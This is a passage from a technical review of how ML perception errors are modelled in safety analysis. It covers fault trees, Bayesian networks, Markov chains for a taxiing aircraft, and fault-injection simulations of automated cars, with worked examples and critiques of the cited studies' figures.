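The ML component contributes about 95% of the risk, so halving the number of missed signs would nearly halve the risk, while more reliable equipment would barely reduce it. Analysts cannot make this comparison with a worksheet that assumes each failure occurs alone.

All three inputs are uncertain. In a tree with only "and" and "or" gates, no basic event can make the top event less likely, so the analyst can find the extremes by entering all the lowest values and then all the highest. If the ML figure lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and the pilot's between 0.005 and 0.05, the result lies between 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the highest value is about 90 times the lowest. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) describes a refinement that replaces each probability with a fuzzy number, a range in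 which some values are treated as more plausible than others. According to the paper, some earlier methods never clearly defined the system failure probability they were calculating.

### Whether an ML error belongs in the tree

Aviation analysts would accept the 10⁻⁵ for equipment in this tree but might object to the 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the ML component, because by convention they leave software errors out of fault trees. This convention makes sense for ordinary software, since nobody can count undiscovered bugs.

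Pai argues that a trained network is different because, once fixed, it gives wrong answers at a stable rate as long as the frequencies of its inputs are stable. If every wrong answer counts as one error, this rate is what ML developers call the generalisation error, which they already estimate from test data. The arithmetic of a fault tree works for any probability of failure, whether the failure comes from a worn part or an unusual image. Pai uses the tree only to set a target for the component, and later tests have to confirm that the component meets it.

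The weak point is the assumption that input frequencies stay stable. They may drift if an airport replaces its signs or the camera's lens becomes scratched. Pai accepts that the failure probability can change in the long run and says that the figure should apply only to a period when the inputs are stable. Seasonal changes are less of a problem, since aviation objectives are averages and a test set can cover a whole year. A lasting change makes the old figure wrong, and the fault tree would not show the error.

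The test data may also be unrepresentative from the start. Bosch researchers used one driving dataset with 199,645 points from highways and 863 from towns. Suppose, using invented rates, that a detector misses 2% of objects on highways and 12% in towns. Its average miss rate over this dataset would be 2.04%, but the true rate for a car that meets half its objects in towns would be 7%.

Rare conditions are harder still. Suppose that one sign in 10,000 has a reflection across it that always defeats the network. These failures alone would use up half of Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A test on 26,393 separate approaches, Pai's calculated sample size, would include fewer than three such signs on average and would have a 7% chance of including none.

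Pai's argument establishes that a fixed network has a failure frequency in a stable environment, but whether anyone can measure it depends on how low the limit is. For a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, a test of realistic size can give a useful estimate. An ML basic event is therefore reasonable in the fault tree for such a condition, as long as the analyst states the operating conditions and the period it applies to. For a catastrophic failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, so the probability given to the ML event would be little more than a guess.

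### An underwater vehicle and its operational profile

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to connect all the steps from the hazard analysis to the measured error rate. They analyse a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables and then returns to its dock. In a simulated water tank, an object-detection network has to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

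According to the hazard analysis, a misclassified object could lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. The analysts turn each pair of cause and consequence into a chain of events and join the chains with gates to form a fault tree. In one tree, the top event is that the vehicle comes too close to the equipment it is inspecting, and a misclassification is one of the basic events. The analysts then choose a tolerable probability for the top event and try different probabilities for the events below it until they find a practical limit for the network.

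The analysts need a benchmark to set the tolerable probability they work back from, and finding one is difficult. Dong and colleagues suggest the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but say there may be too little data on it. They urge the industry to start collecting this data.

They go further in estimating the error rate itself. They define it much as Pai does, as the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input. This depends on the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in actual use. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label, and calculate:

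**P(misclassification) = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ**

Here wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. They estimate eᵢ by testing random points within the cell, and so give the network credit for resisting small disturbances. They tried the method on three artificial problems in which the network classifies points on a square:

| Problem | Error on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by operational profile |
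|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the running example, weighting by the operational profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

The gap between the weighted estimate and the test error is more worrying. If the test points follow the same distribution as inputs in use, the test error directly estimates the same probability, yet with sparse data the test error is almost ten times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness on these simple problems. Another likely cause is the treatment of empty cells. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method assigns it the label that the network gives most often there, so a network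 that is consistently wrong throughout the cell is counted as making no errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data.

The confidence limits do not account for this problem. For the running example, the published upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This limit matches the paper's formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the upper limit would be about 0.88%, which is still less than half the test error.

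Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells. They treat the sampling as the only important source of uncertainty, so they don't account for errors in the profile. They also applied the method to a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the robot's network to resist small disturbances lowered the network's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they conclude that such training can make a component less reliable overall.

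### One cause in several branches

The fault-tree calculation above assumed that the pilot and the ML component fail independently. They often do not, because the same weather affects both. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values.

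*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses such a network to link a car's sensors and brakes to collisions. The car tends to detect obstacles late in the same conditions in which it needs a long distance to stop. Suppose that it hits an obstacle only if both happen together, and that the probabilities (all invented) are as follows:

| Weather | Share of encounters | Late detection | Long stopping distance | Both |
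|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Rain | 10% | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 5.8% | 0.42% |

A fault tree that multiplies the two averages gives 1.9% × 5.8%, or 0.11%. The true figure is 0.42%, almost four times as high, because the two problems coincide in the rain. In a Bayesian network, a single weather node feeds both branches:

**P(both) = Σ P(weather) · P(late | weather) · P(long | weather)**

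To assess the car for a region where it rains 30% of the time, the analyst changes only the weather node. Both branches update, and the result rises to 1.2%. The analyst can also use the network to work backwards from a collision, which in the original region gives a 96% chance that it was raining. An analyst could instead draw a separate fault tree for each kind of weather, but the number of trees would grow quickly once light, traffic and road surface were included.

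Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built a network of this kind for laser sensors (lidar). They mounted four on the roof of a car and drove mostly on highways near Stuttgart. Two experts drew the arrows. In their diagram, weather affects the state of the road and the illumination. Both affect reflections, which affect how often the detector misses an object. Misses also depend on whether something hides the object and whether part of it lies outside the field of view.

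For each combination of causes, the estimated probability of a miss is the number of missed objects divided by the total number of objects. Adee and colleagues calculated this separately for each 20-by-10-metre patch of road around the car. The sensors did best close to the car and missed more of the objects that were largely hidden.

Counting becomes unreliable when there is little data. In some patches the estimated miss rate for fully visible objects was zero, although it was clearly higher in neighbouring patches. Adee and colleagues say that these patches need more data. For instance, if the detector found all 20 objects in a patch, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If an analyst enters the zero into a larger model, the model rules out any accident caused by such a miss.

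They tested the network by having it predict which objects the detector would miss, and it was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on which cause they gave it. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many objects the detector missed. If it missed a quarter of them, always predicting a detection would be right 75% of the time. They also mention that the test data resemble the training data because the car recorded both in sequence at the same places, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

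A Bayesian network can also leave out a shared cause. A follow-up study by Adee, Gansch and colleagues, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), used a statistical test to pick out scenes in which the detector's misses were surprising given the experts' diagram. On average, these were less than 4% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine individually. The experts saw a possible missing cause in 33 of 62 scenes. Dense traffic was among the most frequent of these possible causes, and others included unusual vehicle sizes and cars loaded on a trailer.

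Adding traffic density to the diagram reduced the number of surprising scenes by about 25% for missed objects and 50% for hidden ones. Dense traffic therefore seems to affect both, which the first diagram did not allow for. The experts also suspected that driving in town affects the miss rate, but they had only 863 data points from towns, too few to tell.

Some of the same researchers have since compared the two kinds of model using the example of a car with two different sensors, in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025). The probabilities are made up but realistic. The first sensor has trouble with small or hidden objects, and the second with distant objects and dense traffic. These four conditions are independent in the fault tree, but in the Bayesian network, dense traffic and small size make an object more likely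 to be hidden.

This changes which condition looks most important, so an engineer who relied on the fault tree might spend the whole budget on the wrong one. Ranked by how strongly they affect the probability that the whole system misses something, hidden objects come third of the four conditions in the fault tree but first in the Bayesian network. The fault tree also implies that the system would never miss an object if traffic were always light, because its gates leave no other route to a miss. In the Bayesian network, whose gates are slightly imperfect, light traffic would reduce the probability of a miss by a factor of 3.6.

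In their other example, a detector misses fewer objects in bright images because bright images are more common in good weather, which makes detection easier. High brightness by itself makes detection worse. Brightening every image before the detector processes it therefore raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The differences are small and the data invented, but with real test results it would also be easy to conclude wrongly that brightening helps. Avoiding this mistake requires arrows that show what causes what, and Gansch and colleagues prefer to rely on experts for those.

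### A taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain

Neither kind of model above includes the effect of an error on the next input. If a network misjudges an aircraft's position, the controller steers the wrong way, and the next image shows the taxiway from a worse angle. A Markov chain can model such a sequence using a list of states and the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The two-state chain of hits and misses in the previous section was a small example.

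Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a Markov chain for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. They sorted the distances into five bands and the headings into three. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline, which puts it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

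Modelling the camera and the network in detail would be hopeless, so they replaced both with a confusion matrix from 11,108 test images. For direction, it gives these probabilities:

| Actual direction | Network reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an estimated position and direction from the matrices, the controller chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead, and the aircraft moves to its next state. Their published code contains all the numbers needed to follow the first few steps:

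1. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The controller steers right with a probability of 26.6%, mostly because the network reports that the aircraft is pointing left when it is not.
2. The aircraft is now right of the centreline and pointing right, a direction that the network recognises only about half the time. With a probability of 3.7% the controller steers right again, and the aircraft exceeds 35 degrees. With a probability of 19.9% it steers straight ahead, and the aircraft drifts to the outermost band.
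3. From there, it steers straight ahead again with a probability of 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The chance of leaving the taxiway by this route is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. Across all routes, the aircraft has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of turning too far within three steps. With a perfect network, both chances would be zero.

A real aircraft with such failure rates could hardly taxi. The model is coarse, since every turn moves the aircraft a whole band to one side, so the percentages are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. Păsăreanu and colleagues compare this design with one that has a run-time check on the network, but that comparison belongs with the studies of monitors.

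*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives a more general method. It turns a confusion matrix and a controller into a Markov chain, then calculates the probability that the system meets a requirement written in formal logic, such as always stopping for a pedestrian. The calculation holds the true state of the surroundings fixed, so the result would not cover a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment.

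### Lighting that lasts

The TaxiNet chain draws an independent error at every step. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the images come from one fixed distribution. On a real taxiway, conditions such as darkness persist from one second to the next, so successive errors may not be independent.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network identified the direction correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. Many of the errors in dark images were in the same direction. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, the network was right in 499 dark images but gave the same wrong direction in 621. A controller that repeatedly corrects for this false reading will steer the aircraft off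 the centreline.

They built a separate chain for each kind of light and ran the aircraft through two periods of 20 steps. The table gives the highest probability of straying too far from the centreline, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting in the middle and pointing straight:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
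| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Both kinds mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the single chain that an analyst would get from the undivided test data. Its 30.7% is ten times the figure for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and little more than half the figure for one that taxis in the dark. An operator who saw only this result might reject the system altogether, even though restricting it to daylight would remove most of the risk.

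The aircraft's failure rate also rises proportionally faster than the network's error rate. In the dark, the network misjudges the direction about five times as often as in bright light, but the aircraft fails 18 times as often.

The direction of a bend can matter, as well as weather or light. Watson and colleagues also modelled a small race car that navigates with a laser sensor. Its probability of failure was at most 6.9% over four right-hand bends and 33.8% over four left-hand ones.

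If nobody knows in advance in what order the conditions will come, they offer an upper limit. First they look for a set of starting positions from which the aircraft fails with a probability of no more than ε in any one period and, if it does not fail, ends up within the same set. Over k periods, the probability of failure is then at most:

**1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ**

The limit holds for any order of light and dark, but it rises quickly. With ε at 1%, it passes 60% after 100 periods.

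### Uncertain transition probabilities

Every entry in a confusion matrix is an estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the final probability from the counts behind the entries. The calculation was so slow that they could not get beyond three movements of the aircraft within two hours. Without the intervals, 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

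To calculate the intervals, they also left out every transition that did not occur in the data. In the table of directions, the network did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left. At 95% confidence, the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14%. At that rate, an aircraft already left of the centreline and pointing left would have about a 9 in 10,000 chance of turning further left at the next step, compared with 4 in 100,000 in the published model. The effect on the total is small in this example because most failures happen on the right. In a system that has to meet a limit of 10⁻⁷, wrongly treating one transition as impossible could leave most of the risk out of the estimate.

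Models of road traffic have the same problem with rates. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car with eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether there is a hazard it must brake for. The car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard can cause an accident, but it can also go away, for instance if the vehicle in front speeds up again. In effect, the model calculates the β of a FMECA worksheet as the probability that an accident happens before the car detects the hazard late or the hazard ends. It also derives severity from the state, counting an accident as serious only at the higher speed.

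Popov and colleagues say that matching the average human driver in Germany would mean fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. If a car must brake for 100 hazards an hour (a round figure for illustration), no more than one hazard in ten million may end in an accident. They expect undetected hazards to lead to accidents quite often, so the car can miss very few hazards for their whole duration. A detector that misses several per cent of objects in single images could come close to the target accident rate only if almost all its misses were brief.

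They estimate most of the rates from recordings of human drivers. One transition, in which a car driving fast between intersections begins to brake, occurs 2,870 times in the data, enough to estimate its rate to within about 4%. Another, in which a car driving fast through an intersection begins to brake, occurs twice. Its rate in the model is 1,800 per hour, but if the times before braking are exponentially distributed, as in the model, two observations are compatible with rates from about 220 to 5,000 per hour. Running the model with each of these two extremes would show whether the predicted accident rate depends on this transition's rate.

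## Simulation and fault-injection experiments on operating context

Most of the models in the previous section assume probabilities for the consequences of an error. Engineers can also estimate β, the probability that an error leads to harm, by putting the same error into different simulated scenes and counting how often the vehicle crashes. The estimate varies a great deal with the scene. In the road-traffic model of Popov and colleagues, for example, the same chance of overlooking a hazard leads to more harm on open road than at intersections when the car is fast, but the reverse is true when it is slow.

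### A closed loop with an error in it

A typical experiment repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The simulator calculates the true positions of all vehicles and pedestrians.
2. A perception component, or a model that stands in for one, turns these into a list of perceived objects.
3. The experimenter's software alters the list. It may delete a pedestrian, add a car that does not exist, move an object or hold the list back for half a second.
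4. The planner chooses a path and speed from the altered list, and the controller steers and brakes.
5. The simulator moves the vehicle, which then perceives the scene from its new position.

Engineers call the third step fault injection, a term from hardware testing. After each run, they record whether the vehicle collided and often how close it came. They also run the same scenes without the error, because driving software sometimes causes a collision even when its perception is perfect.

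In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's reaction affects what happens next. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead for half a second, the car can brake harder once detection resumes. An open-loop test on recorded data cannot show this recovery, because the recorded car moves the same way whatever the detector outputs. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* offers its braking calculation as a partial substitute for closed-loop simulation early in development.

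### Six kinds of error at one intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, covers 18,356 simulated runs at a single intersection without traffic lights. A driverless car has to cross a one-way street on which five cars with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. It looks for a gap and adjusts its speed to arrive in the middle of it. In 8,695 runs the researchers added nothing to the ordinary sensor noise, and the car collided in a little over 1% of them. In the other 9,661, their software could inject one of six kinds of error:

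| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| One car missing | 5.2 times |
| Blind region to the left | 4.9 times |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| One phantom car | 2.2 times |
| Information delayed | 1.8 times |
| All distances wrong by the same percentage | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

The details of the error mattered more than its kind. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while the same rotation to the left had no detectable effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line multiplied the odds by 6.1, while the same errors with the third car cut them to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute most of these contrasts to the layout and timing of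 their scene. A worksheet row for "position wrong by 25 degrees" would therefore need at least two values of β at this intersection, and probably others elsewhere.

The ratios understate the effect of an error once it has occurred, because many of the 9,661 runs contained no error. The researchers set the probability of an error at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In about half of the runs, the software decided at random, once at the start, whether an error would be present for the whole run or not at all. On average, only about 18% of these runs can have contained an error, yet the odds of a collision across all of them were 3.9 times the normal level. If the car crashed at the normal rate in the other 82%, it crashed in roughly 20% of the runs with a lasting error, which is an estimate of β for this intersection and this mixture of errors.

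Their second measure, the smallest distance to another car, is harder to trust. It averaged 8.6 metres without injection and 7.0 metres with it, which they interpret as a loss of safety margin. But the distance fell by 1.62 metres at the 1% setting and by 1.52 metres at the 25% setting. At 1%, hardly any of the runs with a single draw contained an error, and in the others an error occurred in only one control cycle in 100 and lasted about 15 milliseconds. Errors this rare can hardly explain the whole reduction, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures show no sign of this problem, since the odds at the 1% and 5% settings were close to normal.

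### Searching for the worst moment

Random injection can waste a lot of computing time, because a car usually recovers from one wrong output. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the moments when it cannot. They worked with two driving systems, one from the chipmaker NVIDIA and one called Apollo from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their measure of safety at any moment is:

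**δ = d_safe − d_stop**

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as δ is positive. They first ran each scenario without faults and recorded it. Then, for every camera frame, they considered 41 possible faults, such as deleting an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. A Bayesian network model of the driving system predicted the car's motion one step after each fault. If δ was positive before the fault and predicted to be zero or negative afterwards, they injected the fault in the simulator.

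In one example, another car cuts in on a motorway and reduces the margin δ from 20 metres to 2. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car crashes. A few seconds earlier, the same fault would have used up only part of the margin.

The method selected 561 faults in three city scenarios in less than four hours, and simulating them took another 54 hours. Simulating every possible fault in one scenario would have taken 615 days. Of the selected faults, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or left its lane. By comparison, 5,000 random injections led to no hazards.

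All 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames. One scenario contributed none, because the car's lane had no other vehicles in it. In another, the danger arose when the car first registered a pedestrian and when it began to brake. The third also had dangerous moments in bends, where the car could lose the lane markings and have no vehicle ahead to follow.

Jha and colleagues chose these faults because they were likely to do harm, so the 82% does not estimate β. There were 295,200 candidates (41 faults in each of 7,200 frames), and the 460 known dangerous faults are about one in 640 of them. That proportion is a lower limit, because the network may have missed other dangerous faults. The random injections do not give a better estimate. If the researchers had drawn all 5,000 from the same candidates, they should have hit about eight of the known dangerous faults, but the random tests also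 included other kinds of fault, such as flipped bits in a processor, and motorway scenarios with the NVIDIA system.

### Flipped bits and learned errors

A flipped bit and a learned error can both make a pedestrian disappear from the object list. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit at any moment, regardless of the scene, but the system then processes the next image afresh and usually gets it right. A learned error, by contrast, lasts as long as the scene looks much the same and recurs in similar scenes.

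Jha and colleagues injected 2,400 bit flips into the graphics processor of the NVIDIA system. About 1.9% of them altered the steering, throttle or brake commands without warning, and none led to a hazard. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, which a backup system can at least detect. These results are reassuring about transient hardware faults, but they do not show how safely the car would drive if its network regularly failed to detect pedestrians in dark clothing.

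Permanent hardware damage is more like a learned error because it persists. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, altered the stored weights of a network that finds vehicles, lane lines and drivable road. Damage along a whole row of weights, or in a pattern like cracked glass, distorted the output more than damage at single points, and lane-line output was affected most. Munir compared the damaged network with the undamaged one, which isolates the effect of the damage but misses errors that both networks make, such as overlooking the same pedestrian. Munir measured only the network's output and left closed-loop tests to future work.

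To represent learned errors, an experimenter therefore has to inject them in the same scenes where the real network makes them, and for the same length of time.

### Models of what a detector gets wrong

A perception error model takes the true list of objects and returns the list that a particular detector might have reported, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. Using such a model takes much less computation than simulating every camera image and laser pulse, and it lets the experimenter vary one property of the errors at a time.

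Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected models of perception errors to Apollo's planner and found that the most harmful pattern of errors depends on the scene. When the car was following a slower vehicle, raising the detection rate helped prevent collisions only up to about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered far more, and a car that detected the vehicle only some of the time could still avoid hitting it if every gap was short.

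In the test with a pedestrian stepping into the road, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame, but the software sometimes lost the pedestrian's history and began tracking them as a new object. When these interruptions became frequent, with a probability approaching 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The planner needs a speed and direction to respond to someone about to enter the car's path, whereas a vehicle ahead is already in the path, so its position alone is enough reason to slow down.

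The 2020 experiments also included a scene with a pedestrian standing in the road. Apollo handled it badly even with perfect perception, so the fault lay in its planner. Without the runs that used perfect perception, an analyst might have blamed the detector.

Traffic speed also affects the outcome. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, losing detection of the vehicle ahead led to fewer collisions in stop-and-go traffic than on a motorway, but it led to many near misses. The car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the errors.

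These researchers chose their errors by hand. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, instead learned them from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. They ran Apollo's perception software on the recordings and compared its output with the human labels. They then divided the surroundings of the car into zones by distance and direction, and into four levels of visibility. For each combination they estimated how often an object switches between detected and missed, and how far off its reported position is. They did this for three sets of sensors and ran each resulting model 500 times in three scenes. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, which they consider as serious as a collision:

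| Scene | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner did not predict the collision. Piazzoni and colleagues had counted an object as detected if the software reported anything suitable within 10 metres of it, and a pedestrian who appears 10 metres from the true position may seem to be on the pavement. A detection rate defined this loosely is a poor measure of safety. Hand-made position errors had made little difference in the 2020 experiments, so the effect of a position error evidently depends on the size and pattern the experimenter chooses.

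Surprisingly, the camera-only car did much better when there was a slow vehicle ahead as well as a pedestrian. The slow vehicle made the car drive more slowly, so it had more time to react. The zeros in the other columns are encouraging, but after 500 runs without a close approach, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

### Real detectors on simulated roads

Some experimenters run the actual detector on simulated camera images, so they do not have to invent or model the errors. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a search for scenes in which Apollo's perception does badly. Of 1,200 runs, 11 ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination. In one of the collisions, Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently until half a second before impact. In some cases, the planner's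 logic was at fault as well as perception.

Collisions are so rare in such tests that comparing two detectors takes many runs. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares five ways of choosing where in the camera image to run the same detector, over 155 routes with three random variations each. The method under study decides where to look based on how the planner reacts to hypothetical objects. It had 2 preventable collisions in 465 runs, while each alternative had between 5 and 8. If the best and worst methods were equally safe, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 in about one of nine comparisons.

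The count of "preventable" collisions excludes side and rear impacts, as well as any collision in which the need to brake arose too late, which for a car travelling at 15 metres per second means less than 2.9 seconds before contact. Most of the collisions on these routes fell outside the definition, and the researchers describe the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

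### Scoring an error by the planner's reaction

Developers who test thousands of versions of a detector need something faster than a closed loop. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed asking how much the detector's errors would change the car's plan. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories to predict where a car will be over roughly the next four seconds, given the objects around it. They run this planner twice, with the true objects and with the detected ones, and compare the predictions:

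**PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position at time t | true objects) ‖ p(position at time t | detected objects) )**

The sum runs over the future time steps. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are the same. A detector therefore scores zero if it is perfect or if its errors don't change the plan.

In one test of the planner-based score, five vehicles at a time were deleted from recorded scenes. The standard nuScenes score hardly changed with the choice of vehicles, but the planner-based score became much worse when the missing vehicles were close or moving fast. When the planner-based score was applied to a leading detector of the time, the worst-scoring moment had a phantom vehicle directly in front of the car, which made the planner expect a stop. The best-scoring moment included several phantom pedestrians, but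 the car was waiting at a traffic light and would have stayed there anyway.

They also showed people pairs of faulty detections from 75 scenes, chosen because the two scores ranked their danger differently. In 79% of 730 answers, people agreed with the planner-based score. This is modest support, because the participants were online workers without special training, and some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

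Errors that change the plan by the same amount can also differ in how dangerous they are. A phantom object that makes the car stop could change the plan as much as a missed pedestrian that makes it drive on, although missing the pedestrian is usually far worse. The score is useful for finding errors that deserve a closed-loop test, but it cannot replace β.

It also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends comparing such scores only if they come from the same planner, which makes it harder to rank detectors in general. β has the same limitation. For example, a planner that slows down whenever a pedestrian is near the kerb gives the detector more time to correct a miss.

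### From scenes to a collision rate

A value of β for one scene does not say how often the vehicle will crash in service. For that, the analyst adds up the contributions of all the situations:

**collision rate = Σ hₛ · eₛ · βₛ**

- hₛ is the exposure, or the share of driving time spent in situation s.
- eₛ is the number of errors per hour in that situation.
- βₛ is the probability of a collision, given an error in that situation.

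The analyst can count encounters instead of hours, and eₛ is then the share of encounters with an error. The following example uses invented figures for two detectors that each encounter 100,000 objects, and assumes that a miss lasts for the whole encounter.

| Situation | Objects | β | Missed by A | Missed by B | Collisions with A | Collisions with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant or parked vehicle | 90,000 | 0.0001 | 9,000 (10%) | 3,600 (4%) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
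| Slower vehicle ahead | 9,000 | 0.01 | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pedestrian crossing close by | 1,000 | 0.2 | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 9,190 | 3,830 | 4.7 | 12.2 |

Detector B has an average recall of 96.2%, compared with 90.8% for detector A. But B would cause more than twice as many collisions, because more of its misses are pedestrians crossing close to the car. Those pedestrians make up only 1% of the objects, so they barely affect the average.

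The example also shows why using a single average value of β is risky. For detector A, about one miss in 2,000 leads to a collision. An engineer who applied this rate to detector B would predict 2 collisions instead of 12. The average β depends on where a detector makes its mistakes, so one detector's average does not apply to another, even on the same roads with the same planner.

### A mean time between failures for motorway driving

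*MTBF Model for AVs*, by Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, applies a sum of this kind to cars that follow other vehicles on German motorways. The result is a mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision that causes severe or fatal injuries. They make several assumptions:

- The planner makes no errors of its own.
- Perception errors occur independently of the traffic situation, and equally often at every speed.
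- Only missed objects matter, because a phantom would have to cause hard braking for more than a second to have a noticeable effect at the distances in their data.
- A severe miss in a dangerous situation always leads to a collision, so β is 1 in those situations and 0 in all others.

The exposure comes from highD, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car is closing on it and could reach it within five seconds.

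| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | | | 19.9% |

About one severe miss in five would therefore end in a collision. (The article gives this factor as 0.176 at one point, but its table and results correspond to 0.199.) By the article's figures, the middle speed range accounts for more than half of the total failure rate, because cars spend most of their time in it. Oboril and colleagues name the slowest range as the main contributor, but it is the most dangerous only per hour.

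The model can calculate an accident rate from a rate of misses, or the reverse. Oboril and colleagues calculate from German accident statistics that human drivers have one severe motorway accident in about 130,000 hours. To match this rate, a car could have no more than one severe miss in about 26,000 hours.

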